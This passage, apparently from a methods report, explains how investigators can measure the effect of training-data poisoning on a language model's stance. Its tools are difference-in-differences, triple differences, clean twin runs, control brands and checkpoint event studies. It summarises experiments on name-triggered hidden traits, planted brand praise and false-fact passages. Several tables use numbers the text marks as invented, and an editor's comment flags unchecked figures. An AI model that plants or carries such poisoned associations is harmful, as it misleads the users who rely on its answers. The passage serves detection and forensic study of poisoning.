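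The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. In one variant, the hidden trait was a fondness for owls, which is closer to a stance than speaking German is. The researchers measured how much more often the model named the owl as its favourite animal when the trigger was present, minus the change for other names. With 10,000 poisoned examples, the rise was 0.4 points without clean data and 49.8 points with 100,000 clean examples. In another variant, training Qwen3-8B on 600 answers that gave outdated names for birds made it sound like a 19th-century writer in 8.1% of its replies to Michael. Adding 20,000 answers with current names raised this to 71.9%. The judge in that test was lenient, so the true rates are probably lower.

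These experiments differ from untriggered poisoning because the German answers depended on the names in the number lists. When the researchers removed the names, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They also fine-tuned small models, almost always with LoRA, and did not test pretraining. The experiments do not show that clean reviews of printers would strengthen planted praise for HP.

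The results still refute an assumption that is easy to make about any poison, namely that its effect belongs to the planted text alone. Let $Y(P,C)$ be the outcome when a model reads poison *P* amid surrounding data *C*, and let *R* be the replacement text. The effect that a twin measures is

$$\tau(C) = Y(P,C) - Y(R,C)$$

and it can differ for every *C*. In the German experiment it was zero with one choice of *C* and very large with another, although the poisoned examples were the same.

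An investigator might extract the suspicious pages from a corpus, fine-tune a small model on them and see no change. This would not clear the pages, because the test has to include the data that surrounded them in the original run, or at least a fair sample of it. Text of the same kind matters most, so a test of planted printer reviews should include other printer reviews. Such text might help a model attach the praise to HP instead of to printers in general, by the same logic that attached German to Michael, but this is a conjecture. Four runs would test it, using the poison and its replacement, each with many ordinary printer reviews and with none. If the gap between poison and replacement is the same with and without the ordinary reviews, those reviews do not matter.

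<!-- Note to the editor: S1 (the copy of the Nature article) is not used here. The researcher's note says the tool barred the article and said not to look for it elsewhere, and nothing shows that anyone has cleared it. The account of Waight et al. rests on the other pages and on the section brief. These details come from the brief alone and need checking: the 144 prompts, the matching of the unscripted articles, the English instruction tuning, the use of LoRA and the 52.8% figure. The discussion of recency and LoRA is reasoning from those facts, not a report of the authors' own caveats. The other arms' win rates were not in the pages, so the share remaining is worked with an invented 70%. -->

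## Difference-in-differences across entities and training runs

An investigator who has both control entities and a clean twin can combine them using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated group over the same period.

The scores below are invented. A developer starts two training runs from one checkpoint. The training data for one run contains planted praise for a printer brand, and the data for the other contains replacement text instead. An investigator scores the model's stance toward the brand and toward a group of control brands at the shared checkpoint and at the end of each run.

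| | Shared checkpoint | End of clean run | End of poisoned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50% | 58% | 71% |
| Average of the controls | 51% | 58% | 60% |

### Four estimates from one set of scores

The simplest estimate compares the target's score before and after the poisoned run, which gives 71 − 50 = 21 points. The controls rose by 9 points in the same run, and subtracting their rise leaves 12. Comparing the target's final score in the poisoned run with its final score in the clean run gives 71 − 58 = 13.

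The remaining estimate uses all three contrasts at once. Let $Y$ be a score, with subscript *a* for the target and *c* for the controls, 0 for the checkpoint and 1 for the end of training, and superscript *P* for the poisoned run and *N* for the run with no poison. The investigator compares the target with the controls in each run, then subtracts one result from the other:

$$\left[(Y^P_{a1}-Y_{a0})-(Y^P_{c1}-Y_{c0})\right]-\left[(Y^N_{a1}-Y_{a0})-(Y^N_{c1}-Y_{c0})\right] = (21-9)-(8-7) = 11$$

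Because both runs start from the same checkpoint, each starting score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, leaving only the final scores:

$$(Y^P_{a1}-Y^N_{a1})-(Y^P_{c1}-Y^N_{c1}) = (71-58)-(60-58) = 11$$

This estimate therefore doesn't need a score for the checkpoint, and scoring the checkpoint separately for each run would only add noise. If the runs had started from different checkpoints, the starting scores would not cancel, and the investigator would need all eight scores.

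Economists call this a triple difference. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) describes it as a design for treatments that require two conditions, such as a policy that only some states adopt and that applies only to women. Here, the two conditions are that a stance score comes from the poisoned run and that it concerns the target brand.

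### What each estimate leaves in

Suppose that the influences on a score simply add up. The target's final score in the poisoned run is then

$$Y^P_{a1} = Y_{a0} + g + h_a + n^P + m^P_a + \tau$$

Here *g* is drift that all the brands share, and $h_a$ is extra drift specific to the target. Both would occur in either run. The term $n^P$ is anything that raises or lowers every brand's score in the poisoned run alone, and $m^P_a$ is noise that affects only the target's score in that run. The poison effect is *τ*. The controls have their own $h_c$ and $m^P_c$, and instead of *τ* they have a spillover *s*, the poison's effect on brands it was not about. The clean run has no *τ* or *s*.

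| Estimate | Result | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 21 | $g + h_a + n^P + m^P_a$ |
| Target against controls, poisoned run | 12 | $(h_a-h_c)+(m^P_a-m^P_c)-s$ |
| Poisoned run against clean twin | 13 | $(n^P-n^N)+(m^P_a-m^N_a)$ |
| All three contrasts | 11 | $(m^P_a-m^N_a)-(m^P_c-m^N_c)-s$ |

Suppose the new training data also contain genuine positive reviews of the target, which raise its score by 6 points in both runs, to 64% and 77%. The before-and-after estimate rises from 21 to 27 points. The comparison with controls also rises, from 12 to 18, because the controls got no such reviews. The twin comparison stays at 13 and the full combination at 11.

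The combination also removes errors that the twin comparison alone does not. For example, if the planted pages make answers longer and the judge gives longer answers higher scores, the target's score rises in the poisoned run but not in its twin. The controls' scores rise by the same amount in the poisoned run, so subtracting their increase removes the error.

The controls ended 2 points higher in the poisoned run than in the clean one. If run noise or the judge caused this difference, subtracting it is correct, which gives 11. But if praise for one printer brand made the model more positive about printers in general, the 2 points are part of what the poison did, and 13 is closer to its effect on the target. A researcher can't tell from these scores alone which explanation is right, so they should report both numbers. A later section covers this kind of spillover.

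### Where researchers have used these comparisons

Lesci and colleagues used difference-in-differences within a single training run to measure how well the Pythia models memorised their training text. The treated group was a batch of passages that the model was trained on at a known step, and the untreated group was a validation set held out of training. For each later checkpoint, they calculated the change in the batch's log-likelihood since just before that step and subtracted the validation set's change over the same period. They found that larger models memorised more and for longer, and that memorisation also depended on a passage's place in the training order.

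They also considered a simpler estimate, which compares the two groups at a single checkpoint. It is unbiased only if the treated and validation passages come from the same distribution. Difference-in-differences needs only their average changes to match, so it still works if the validation passages are harder, as long as the difference in difficulty stays constant.

Banaei and colleagues came close to the full combination, but for documents rather than stances. They paired each inserted document with a similar held-out one and measured the effects against an exact twin run. Over 4,832 pairs, training on the inserted document once raised its log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner's, with a 95% interval of 0.0212 to 0.0229 (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). The average effect is clear, but the inserted document gained more than its partner in only 85.4% of pairs.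 An investigator of poisoning usually has only one target, and in this experiment a single pair would have failed to show the effect about one time in seven.

Speck and Shepard also compared across both passages and runs, scoring the same passage in models that had and had not been trained on it. The effects 49 updates after the replacement were similar for fluent attested passages (0.0389 nats) and fluent fabricated ones (0.0437 nats). The models later lost what they had learned.

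No published study appears to report all three contrasts for a model's stance. Graf and colleagues compared poisoned and clean runs but gave no scores for control entities. Clarke and colleagues used controls within a run, but their poison had a trigger. In their experiment with outdated bird names, the average rate of old-fashioned replies for two control names was at most 6.1%.

### The assumption of parallel trends

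Comparing the target with controls in one run works only if both would have changed equally without the poison. This is the assumption of parallel trends. As Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, state it, with the periods renumbered to match the example,

$$E\left[Y_{i1}(0)-Y_{i0}(0)\mid D_i=1\right] = E\left[Y_{i1}(0)-Y_{i0}(0)\mid D_i=0\right]$$

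where *E* is an average, $Y(0)$ is the outcome without treatment, and $D_i$ is 1 for treated units and 0 for the rest. The assumption supplies the target's final score without the poison by adding the controls' change to its starting score, which gives 50 + (60 − 51) = 59%. The estimate of 12 is the distance from there to 71%.

A second assumption is that the treatment has no effect before it begins. In a poisoning case, this means the starting checkpoint was not trained on any of the planted text. If an earlier corpus contained part of the campaign, the target's starting score is too high and the estimated effect is too low.

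The parallel trends assumption can hold even if the poisoner chooses a target that the model dislikes, since the target and controls may start at different levels. It fails if the poisoner chooses a target that was about to rise relative to the controls anyway, and real poisoners may often do so. A company that pays for planted praise is probably also advertising, sending samples to reviewers and launching new products, all of which would improve the model's stance toward it in the next update even if nobody had planted anything. Lesci and colleagues had an easier case because the training program shuffled their passages, so nothing about a passage determined when the model read it.

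The full combination replaces this assumption with a weaker one:

$$E\left[Y^P_{a1}(0)-Y^N_{a1}\right] = E\left[Y^P_{c1}(0)-Y^N_{c1}\right]$$

The design assumes that, without the poison, the gap between the two runs would have been the same for the target as for the controls. If the poison is the only systematic difference between the runs, both gaps would have been zero on average without it. The target and controls can drift differently, as long as the difference is the same in both runs. *The Triple Difference Estimator* (Olden and Møen, 2022) makes the general point that the difference between two biased difference-in-differences estimates is unbiased if their biases are equal, so the design needs one parallel-trends assumption rather than two. In the example, the target gained 1 point relative to the controls in the clean run, which had no poison. That point is the bias in the estimate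 of 12, and subtracting it gives 11.

Without a clean run, parallel trends can fail because of news about a single brand, or because drift depends on where an entity starts, as Parikh and others have found. Suppose that a gap between two brands shrinks to a fraction *ρ* of its original size during clean training. The correct estimate from the poisoned run would then be

$$(Y^P_{a1}-Y^P_{c1})-\rho\,(Y_{a0}-Y_{c0})$$

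Difference-in-differences assumes that gaps persist in full (*ρ* = 1), while comparing only the final scores assumes that they vanish (*ρ* = 0). A third method estimates *ρ* from how well the controls' starting scores predict their final ones. *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (2019) compares difference-in-differences with this kind of adjustment.

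In the example, the target starts 1 point below its controls, so the estimate is 11 + *ρ*, which lies between 11 and 12 for any *ρ* from 0 to 1. If the target had started 20 points above its controls, the choice of *ρ* could have changed the estimate by 20 points.

### Ceilings and the choice of scale

Percentage scores cannot exceed 100, and this limit alone can make the parallel trends assumption fail. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) gives an example in which the control group's average rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the treated group starts at 0.7. Under parallel trends, the treated group's average would have reached 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 without treatment, which is impossible for an average of zeros and ones.

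The problem starts well below the ceiling. The log-odds of a score *p*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, have no upper or lower limit. Suppose clean training adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every brand:

| Starting score | Starting log-odds | Log-odds after drift | Score after drift | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 12.2 points |
| 90% | 2.197 | 2.697 | 93.7% | 3.7 points |

The same drift in log-odds can produce very different changes in percentage points. If the target starts at 50%, its control starts at 90%, and both drift up by 0.5 in log-odds, subtracting the control's percentage-point change from the target's gives a false poison effect of about 8.6 points in the target's favor. If the starting points are swapped, the same drift looks like hostile poisoning of the same size.

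The two scales can even give effects with opposite signs. Suppose a target rises from 90% to 95% while its controls rise from 50% to 60%. In percentage points, the target rose by 5 and the controls by 10, so the effect is −5. In log-odds, the target rose by 0.75 and the controls by 0.41, so the effect is +0.34. Barkowski (2021), in *Interpretation of nonlinear difference-in-differences*, shows a similar reversal, with an effect of −630 in the original units and +0.25 in logarithms. Barkowski advises using the scale on which parallel trends are believable, because they generally cannot hold on both unless the two groups start at the same average or the untreated group's average does not change.

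Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that parallel trends hold under every order-preserving transformation of the outcome essentially only if treatment is as good as random, the distribution of untreated outcomes doesn't change over time, or the population is a mixture of those two cases. They add that parallel trends in a yes-or-no outcome still hold after any such transformation, which can only change the values given to "yes" and "no". Although each test question here has a yes-or-no result, this doesn't cover taking log-odds, which transforms the average over many questions.

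The full combination can be redone in log-odds. The target's final scores of 71% and 58% become 0.895 and 0.323, and the controls' 60% and 58% become 0.405 and 0.323:

$$(0.895-0.323)-(0.405-0.323) \approx 0.49$$

The odds are therefore about 1.6 times what they would have been without the poison. To return to percentage points, we add the controls' difference of 0.083 to the target's log-odds in the clean run. This gives 0.405, or 60%, as the target's expected score without the poison, so the effect is again 11 points. Both scales give the same effect because the target and controls had the same score in the clean run, which is one of Barkowski's exceptions. If the controls had scored 88% in the clean run and 90% in the poisoned one, their difference would still be 2 points, but the effect calculated from log-odds would be 8.1 points instead of 11.

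Assuming parallel trends in a transformed average is standard practice. Wooldridge (2023), in *Simple approaches to nonlinear difference-in-differences with panel data*, calls this an "index" version of the assumption. *Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences with Repeated Cross Sections* extends the method to data with a fresh sample each time, which would suit a test that uses new questions at every checkpoint. Some stance tests have three outcomes, such as support, neutrality and opposition. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a version for several categories, proposed by Boussim, that assumes parallel trends in the log ratios of the categories' probabilities. With two categories, this is the same as assuming parallel trends in log-odds.

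Log-odds are not automatically the right scale. A log-odds estimate of the untreated outcome always falls between 0% and 100%, but it is still wrong if drift is really equal in percentage points. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) recommends reporting log-odds results alongside ordinary ones as a sensitivity test. The clean run can also help decide which scale to use. If controls that start at 50% and 80% rise in that run by similar amounts in log-odds but not in percentage points, log-odds are the better choice.

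Barkowski's yes-or-no outcomes come from a hidden continuous quantity, with "yes" recorded whenever it is zero or more. Economists can rarely measure such a quantity, but in the swapped-name test it is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, which anyone who can read the model's probabilities can calculate. Averaging this difference over the questions avoids the ceiling. Drift could still be unequal on this scale, but not because of a limit on the scores.

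### The regression form

With many entities, runs and checkpoints, a regression does the subtraction. For entity *e* in run *r* at checkpoint *t*,

$$Y_{ert} = \alpha_{er} + \lambda_{rt} + \mu_{et} + \beta D_{ert} + \varepsilon_{ert}$$

$D_{ert}$ is 1 for the target in the poisoned run after the poison begins, and 0 otherwise. $\alpha_{er}$ absorbs each entity's usual level in each run, $\lambda_{rt}$ absorbs anything that affects all entities in one run at one checkpoint, and $\mu_{et}$ absorbs anything that affects one entity in both runs, such as news. $\beta$ is the estimate, and $\varepsilon_{ert}$ is the error. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna use nearly the same equation, except that their last set of terms is common to all units eligible for treatment.

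Each term has to cover a pair of dimensions. A regression with separate terms for entity, run and checkpoint assumes that all brands drift equally and that the two runs differ by a constant amount, even at the checkpoint they share. Applied to the eight averages in the example, it gives 12.5 points, while the regression with paired terms gives a *β* of exactly 11.

When the runs share a starting checkpoint, the investigator can drop the starting scores and fit

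$$Y_{er} = a_e + b_r + \beta D_{er} + \varepsilon_{er}$$

to the final scores alone. This is the usual two-way regression for difference-in-differences, with training runs in place of time periods. On the four final averages, it also gives 11. Neither regression says how uncertain that figure is, because each has as many terms as there are averages to fit. A later section covers standard errors.

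The regression is less reliable when the treatment starts at different times for different entities. An experimenter might save compute by planting praise for one brand early in a run and for another brand later. According to Roth and colleagues, ordinary two-way regressions then use already-treated entities as controls for others. If the effects vary, the estimate can have the opposite sign from every individual effect.

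Triple differences have another problem when the groups contain different shares of eligible units. In a simulation by Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, the true effect was 10, but pooling all the not-yet-treated groups into one comparison group produced a negative estimate in all 1,000 trials. They recommend comparing the treated group with one not-yet-treated group at a time and then combining the estimates. In a poisoning experiment, that means comparing the poisoned run with each clean run separately, especially if the researchers scored different brands in different runs.

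Their paper also warns against simply subtracting one difference-in-differences estimate from another when parallel trends hold only among units with similar characteristics, such as brands with similar numbers of mentions. Runs trained on different corpora have this problem, but exact twins mostly avoid it if the investigator scores the same brands in both, because without the poison the twins would differ only by noise.

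### How wrong the assumption would have to be

Parallel trends are rarely exact, so it helps to know how large a departure would change the conclusion. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, write an estimate *β* as the sum of the true effect and the difference in trends that would have occurred anyway:

$$\beta = \tau + \delta$$

Comparing the target with controls in one run gives a *β* of 12. If the target would have gained 5 points relative to the controls without the poison, the true effect is 7, and if it would have gained 12, the effect is zero. Nobody can observe *δ* after the poison begins, but earlier checkpoints show how far the target and controls moved apart before then, which helps in judging how large *δ* could plausibly be.

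One of Rambachan and Roth's restrictions says that the difference in trends over any interval after treatment is at most $\bar M$ times the largest difference over any interval before it:

$$|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t| \le \bar M \max_{s<0} |\delta_{s+1}-\delta_s|$$

The breakdown value is the smallest $\bar M$ at which the conclusion fails. Because the restriction applies to each interval between checkpoints, small departures can accumulate. Suppose the estimate is 12 points and the largest relative movement between consecutive checkpoints before the poison was 3 points. If the poisoned stage lasts four intervals, *δ* can reach $4 \times 3 \times \bar M = 12\bar M$, so the breakdown value is 1, compared with 4 for a single interval. Departures no larger than one that occurred before the poison could then explain the whole estimate, if they all went in the same direction.

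Using the largest earlier departure may be too cautious. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalises the method to other summaries, such as the average. If the average departure was 1.5 points, the limit becomes $6\bar M$ and the breakdown value rises to 2. As with the controls, the investigator should choose the summary before seeing the result.

A steady trend before the poisoned stage calls for a different restriction. Suppose the target had been gaining 1 point per interval relative to the controls. If that trend continued through the four intervals of the poisoned stage, it would account for 4 of the 12 points and leave 8. Rambachan and Roth let the slope change by at most *M* per interval, which could add up to $M(1+2+3+4) = 10M$ points over the four intervals. At *M* = 0.8, the change in slope could account for all 8 remaining points.

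These calculations treat the scores as exact. Rambachan and Roth's method, implemented in their software package HonestDiD, also accounts for noise in both the estimate and the earlier trends, so its breakdown values would be lower.

A breakdown value also has to be judged against what else happened during training. Roth and colleagues note that a departure twice the earlier maximum may be implausible in quiet times but quite possible if a recession began with the treatment. A change of training method is like the recession in this example. Pretraining checkpoints may show small, steady drift, but that drift is a poor guide to later drift if the poisoned stage also included preference optimisation, which moved brand picks sharply in Parikh's models.

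When no single group of controls is convincing, an investigator can use two groups to estimate a range for the poison effect. Roth and colleagues describe a method by Ye and others that assumes the target's untreated trend lies between the trends of the two groups. Little-known brands tended to rise more than famous ones in Parikh's study, so one group might be less famous than the target and the other more famous. If the less famous group rose by 12 points in the example and the more famous one by 6, the target's rise of 21 would imply a poison effect of between 9 and 15 points.

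When the comparison uses both control entities and twin runs, earlier checkpoints can't provide a scale for *δ*, because the two runs were the same model until they split. Roth and colleagues point out that the method needs only an effect estimate and a placebo estimate, provided the researcher is willing to use the size of the placebo estimate to limit the bias in the effect estimate. Each control can serve as a placebo if the investigator treats it as the target, compares it with the remaining controls across the two runs, and records the false effect. If the largest false effect is 2.5 points, the target's own departure would have to be 4.4 times as large to account for the full 11 points.

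## Checkpoints saved before, during and after the poison

A holdout checkpoint gives the model's starting score, and a developer can train from it twice, once with the poison and once without. Without the second run, the starting score alone cannot correct for later drift.

To know that a checkpoint really is a holdout, the investigator needs a record of which documents the model read at which step.

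### Why a mid-run checkpoint differs from a finished model

Many developers use a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve towards a planned final step. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open models trained on Japanese and English text, points out that the learning rate has already partly decayed by the middle of such a run. How far it has fallen depends on the run's planned length. Two models could train on the same 2 trillion tokens and still differ because one run was planned to stop at 3 trillion and the other at 10 trillion.

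The LLM-jp team instead kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. Whenever they wanted a finished model, they copied the current one and lowered the rate to zero while training the copy, and they continued training the original at the full rate. They made three such branches of their 8-billion-parameter model, ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. In each branch, benchmark scores rose rapidly once the rate began to fall.

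Those benchmarks measured skills, but stance scores could jump in the same way. Comparing a holdout saved at the full learning rate with a finished model would then count the effect of the decay as part of the change in stance. To avoid this, an investigator can train a copy of the holdout on clean text while lowering the learning rate to zero, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did with a public checkpoint. The copy then needs the same post-training as the suspect model, so that the two are equally finished. In the LLM-jp model's first phase, a decay branch took 100,000 updates, or about 210 billion tokens, which is 3% of that phase. The comparison still does not show how the later clean data would have affected the stance.

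### Difference-in-differences over checkpoints

Lesci and colleagues worked out how to use a whole series of checkpoints. They gave each passage *x* a treatment step *g*, the step at which the model trains on it, and each saved model a checkpoint step *c*. Passages that the model never trains on have $g=\infty$. If $Y_c(x;g)$ is the passage's log-likelihood at checkpoint *c* and $G(x)$ is the step at which the model actually read it, the average memorisation is

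$$\tau_{g,c} = E\left[Y_c(x;g) - Y_c(x;\infty) \mid G(x)=g\right]$$

Never-trained passages stand in for the second term, which nobody can observe. This takes the two assumptions described in the previous section. Trends have to be parallel from checkpoint $g-1$ onwards, and a passage must have no effect before step *g* (no anticipation), which makes that checkpoint a clean baseline. The estimator is then

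$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \left[\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\right] - \left[\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\right]$$

where the bars denote averages. Each group of passages has its own holdout, the last checkpoint before the model read that group.

Subtracting a baseline also adds the baseline's noise. If every score has variance $\sigma^2$ and a passage's scores at the two checkpoints have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the change is $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. Passage scores should meet that condition, because a passage with unusual vocabulary is hard to predict at both checkpoints. A stance score from twenty questions may not, and subtracting the baseline could then make the estimate less precise than comparing final scores.

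Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a set of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had published a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the researchers grouped the text between each checkpoint and the next, as if the model had trained on it all at once. They sampled 100 passages from each group and 2,000 from text held out of training, and scored them all at 96 checkpoints covering the first pass through the data.

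Memorisation grew with model size, and the smallest model showed none that lasted. The gain immediately after training on a passage was greatest early in training, and it rose and fell with the learning rate. But by the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten many of the early passages, and they retained the last ones best. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes each passage change the weights more, but also overwrites more of the changes left by earlier passages, whereas a low rate does less of both. On average, memorisation levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model trained on a passage. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the pattern in the 410-million-parameter model.

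If stance behaves the same way, the effect of planted praise may look larger at a checkpoint saved just after the praise than at the end of the run, so each estimate has to be labeled with its checkpoint.

The measured effect also depends on the score. When Lesci and colleagues scored the 410-million-parameter model by how often its top guess for the next token was right, instead of by log-likelihood, most of the immediate effect disappeared. A test that records only which brand a model picks could likewise miss a shift in the underlying probabilities.

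### From passages to brands

The method carries over to stance with some substitutions.

| Memorisation | Stance |
|---|---|
| A passage | A brand or other entity |
| The passage's log-likelihood | The model's stance towards the entity |
| The step at which the model reads the passage | The step at which it reads the first planted document |
| Passages that the model never trains on | Control entities |
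| An average over 100 passages | Usually a single target |

The loss in the last row is serious. Lesci and colleagues make claims only about groups of passages, because too many peculiarities of a single passage can affect its score, whereas a poisoning case usually concerns one brand. Control entities also differ from passages the model never trained on, since the model keeps training on ordinary text about these entities throughout the run.

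Treatment is less clear-cut because many documents treat one entity. A model might train on ten planted pages in one interval, none in the next and fifty in the third. Its stance depends on how many pages it has trained on, when it did so and how much their effect has since faded. Some difference-in-differences methods allow treatment to switch on and off, but according to Roth and colleagues they may assume that the outcome depends only on the current treatment. That assumption fails here because the effects of earlier pages persist in the weights.

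The greatest difficulty is random order. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data. This helped Lesci and colleagues, but in a poisoning case it spreads the planted pages over the entire run. With *n* pages spread at random over *T* steps, the first arrives on average at step

$$\frac{T}{n+1}$$

If 1,000 poisoned pages are spread randomly over 100,000 training steps, the first will appear at about step 100 on average. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the only checkpoint from before the poison will usually be the random starting weights, which have no meaningful stance towards anything.

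An investigator can still compare an early checkpoint with a later one, but this compares a small dose of poison with a larger one. The difference may be tiny even if the poison has a large effect, as it was between the two higher poison rates in Graf and colleagues' largest untuned model. If the model had already reached such a plateau by the early checkpoint, later checkpoints would show almost no further rise. Roth and colleagues mention "fuzzy" designs for cases where every group is partly treated from the start and exposure increases in one of them, but poison that arrives at a steady rate provides no such increase.

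If the planted text enters only with a new corpus, as it can in continued pretraining, every earlier checkpoint is clean. The LLM-jp team switched corpora after about 6.3 trillion tokens. However, the switch also brought in a newer code collection and a large mathematics corpus, and the team quadrupled the number of passages per update for the 8-billion-parameter model. Any of these changes could also shift the model's stance at that point. An experimenter can avoid this problem by holding the poison back until a chosen step and changing nothing else at that step.

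### Plotting the gap between target and controls

With several checkpoints from before and after the first planted document, the investigator can plot the difference between the target and its controls over time, which economists call an event-study plot. For each checkpoint, the investigator subtracts the controls' average score from the target's, then subtracts the same gap at the last clean checkpoint, numbered 0 below. The scores below are invented.

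| Checkpoint | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 52% | 53% | 55% | 61% | 68% | 69% |
| Controls | 50% | 52% | 54% | 56% | 58% | 60% | 61% |
| Gap | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Plotted value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

The target and the controls were both rising before the poison, so the plotted line stays close to zero. It then climbs to 9 points within two checkpoints.

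Noise in the gap at checkpoint 0 shifts all the other plotted values. If that gap were measured 2 points too low, they would all be 2 points too high. Using the average of the four clean checkpoints as the baseline reduces this risk, and here it changes the final estimate only from 9 to 8.75. But the average includes earlier checkpoints, so it requires parallel trends over a longer period. If the gap had been growing by 1 point per checkpoint even without the poison, the estimate at checkpoint 1 would be 1 point too high with the last clean checkpoint as the baseline and 2.5 points too high with the average. Roth and colleagues prefer the last clean checkpoint when scores are strongly correlated over time or when parallel trends are doubtful over long periods.

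Scores also fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* scored each run every 1,000 steps and called a gain stable only if its average over the second half of training exceeded its standard deviation over the same period. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), averaging scores over checkpoints made decisions based on small models 2.4% more accurate over 30 tasks. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that averaging neighbouring checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model made its outputs change less from one checkpoint to the next, especially with longer averaging windows. In a poisoning study, averaging windows should not span the first planted document, because that would mix the clean baseline with the poison's effect.

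### What a flat line before the poison proves

A flat line before the poison shows that the target and controls were moving together, which makes it less likely that they were already drifting apart. It does not prove that they would have kept moving together. Roth and colleagues borrow an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang, in which the average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Puberty explains the divergence, but the parallel trends before it could lead someone to wrongly attribute it to bar mitzvahs. A falling learning rate could cause a similar mistake here. The gap between target and controls may stay flat while the rate is constant, then change when the rate starts to fall, which may also be when the planted corpus arrives.

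The line may also look flat because the test is too weak to detect a slope. Suppose the gap grows by 1 point per checkpoint without any poison, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 points. A test on two neighbouring clean checkpoints would detect this drift about 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. Four checkpoints into the poisoned stage, the same drift would have added 4 points, and a test of that change would falsely indicate an effect of the poison 29% of the time.

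Such a check can give little protection. In *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, Ghose Chowdhury (2026) simulated data with no treatment effect, in which the two groups drifted apart by 0.1 standard deviations per period. The analysis wrongly reported an effect in 71.7% of all simulations and in 24.9% of those that passed a test for earlier trends. The second figure is nearly five times the intended rate. When the drift was half as large, the test detected it in only 63% of simulations, even with 1,000 units, and a poisoning case may have only a dozen entities.

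Keeping only the cases that pass the test can make the estimate worse. Suppose the gap is rising steadily, but the last clean checkpoint gives a low reading by chance. The trend before the poison then looks flat, so the case passes. That low reading is also the baseline, so it exaggerates the later rise. *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) shows that when the underlying trend runs in one direction, selecting the cases that pass adds to the existing bias under reasonable conditions.

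A better test starts from the assumption that the earlier differences were large, say at least 2 points, and calls the line flat only if the data rule this out. With few or noisy checkpoints, this test will usually fail, as it should. Roth and colleagues note that it still does not guarantee a valid interval for the effect. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024), on comparisons of very few units over many periods, stresses that passing such a test is neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying the effect. Ghose Chowdhury therefore recommends reporting the estimate whether or not the study passes the test, together with a sensitivity analysis such as the breakdown value in the previous section.

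### Abrupt changes in *Layer of Truth*

Churina and colleagues tracked the effects of poison across a series of checkpoints, though they studied facts rather than stances. The February 2026 version of *Layer of Truth* pairs each question with a true answer and a plausible false one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. The researchers wrote many passages asserting one answer or the other, in styles from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 of these facts. In each run, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the passages asserted the false answer, and training lasted about 12,000 updates.

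After training with 10% false passages, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% with equal numbers of true and false passages, and to more than 55% at the two highest ratios. The share of answers that matched neither version changed much less, so the models mostly replaced the true answer with the false one instead of becoming vague. The ratios are far above realistic poison rates because the training data contained only passages about these facts.

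Churina and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of the true and false answers at each checkpoint to see when preferences changed. The preferences stayed level for long stretches and then flipped quickly. When the training data contained only false passages, a visible shift came after about 1,000 updates. The paper gives this as roughly 100,000 tokens, but at its setting of 1,024 tokens per update, the total would be about a million.

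The researchers interpret the jumps as a threshold, below which the false association stays latent, but there are simpler possible explanations. When only the preferred answer is counted, a gradual change in the difference between the answers' log-probabilities looks like a sudden flip when it crosses zero. The learning rate was also near its peak around update 1,000 and fell afterwards, which would concentrate change early in the run. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on false passages, the average score difference between the first tokens of the true and false answers went from +0.5 at update 100 to −4.8 at update 1,161 and −7.3 at update 11,610. About two thirds of that change came in the first tenth of the run, but three checkpoints are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep slope.

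Update 100 is also a poor baseline. For part of their analysis, Churina and colleagues used checkpoints from updates 100 to 1,200 to represent the model before serious corruption, although it had been trained on false passages since the first update. By update 100, the largest model trained only on false passages was already giving 25 as the answer to 5 × 6. The proper baseline was the original Qwen model, which was available and had not been trained on any of the poison.

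The graded ratios provide better evidence of cause than the timing does. All the runs used passages about the same facts and lasted about the same time, so drift from further training cannot easily explain why false answers rose from under 10% to over 55%. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on unpoisoned text, but report only its scores on four general benchmarks, not on the 52 facts.

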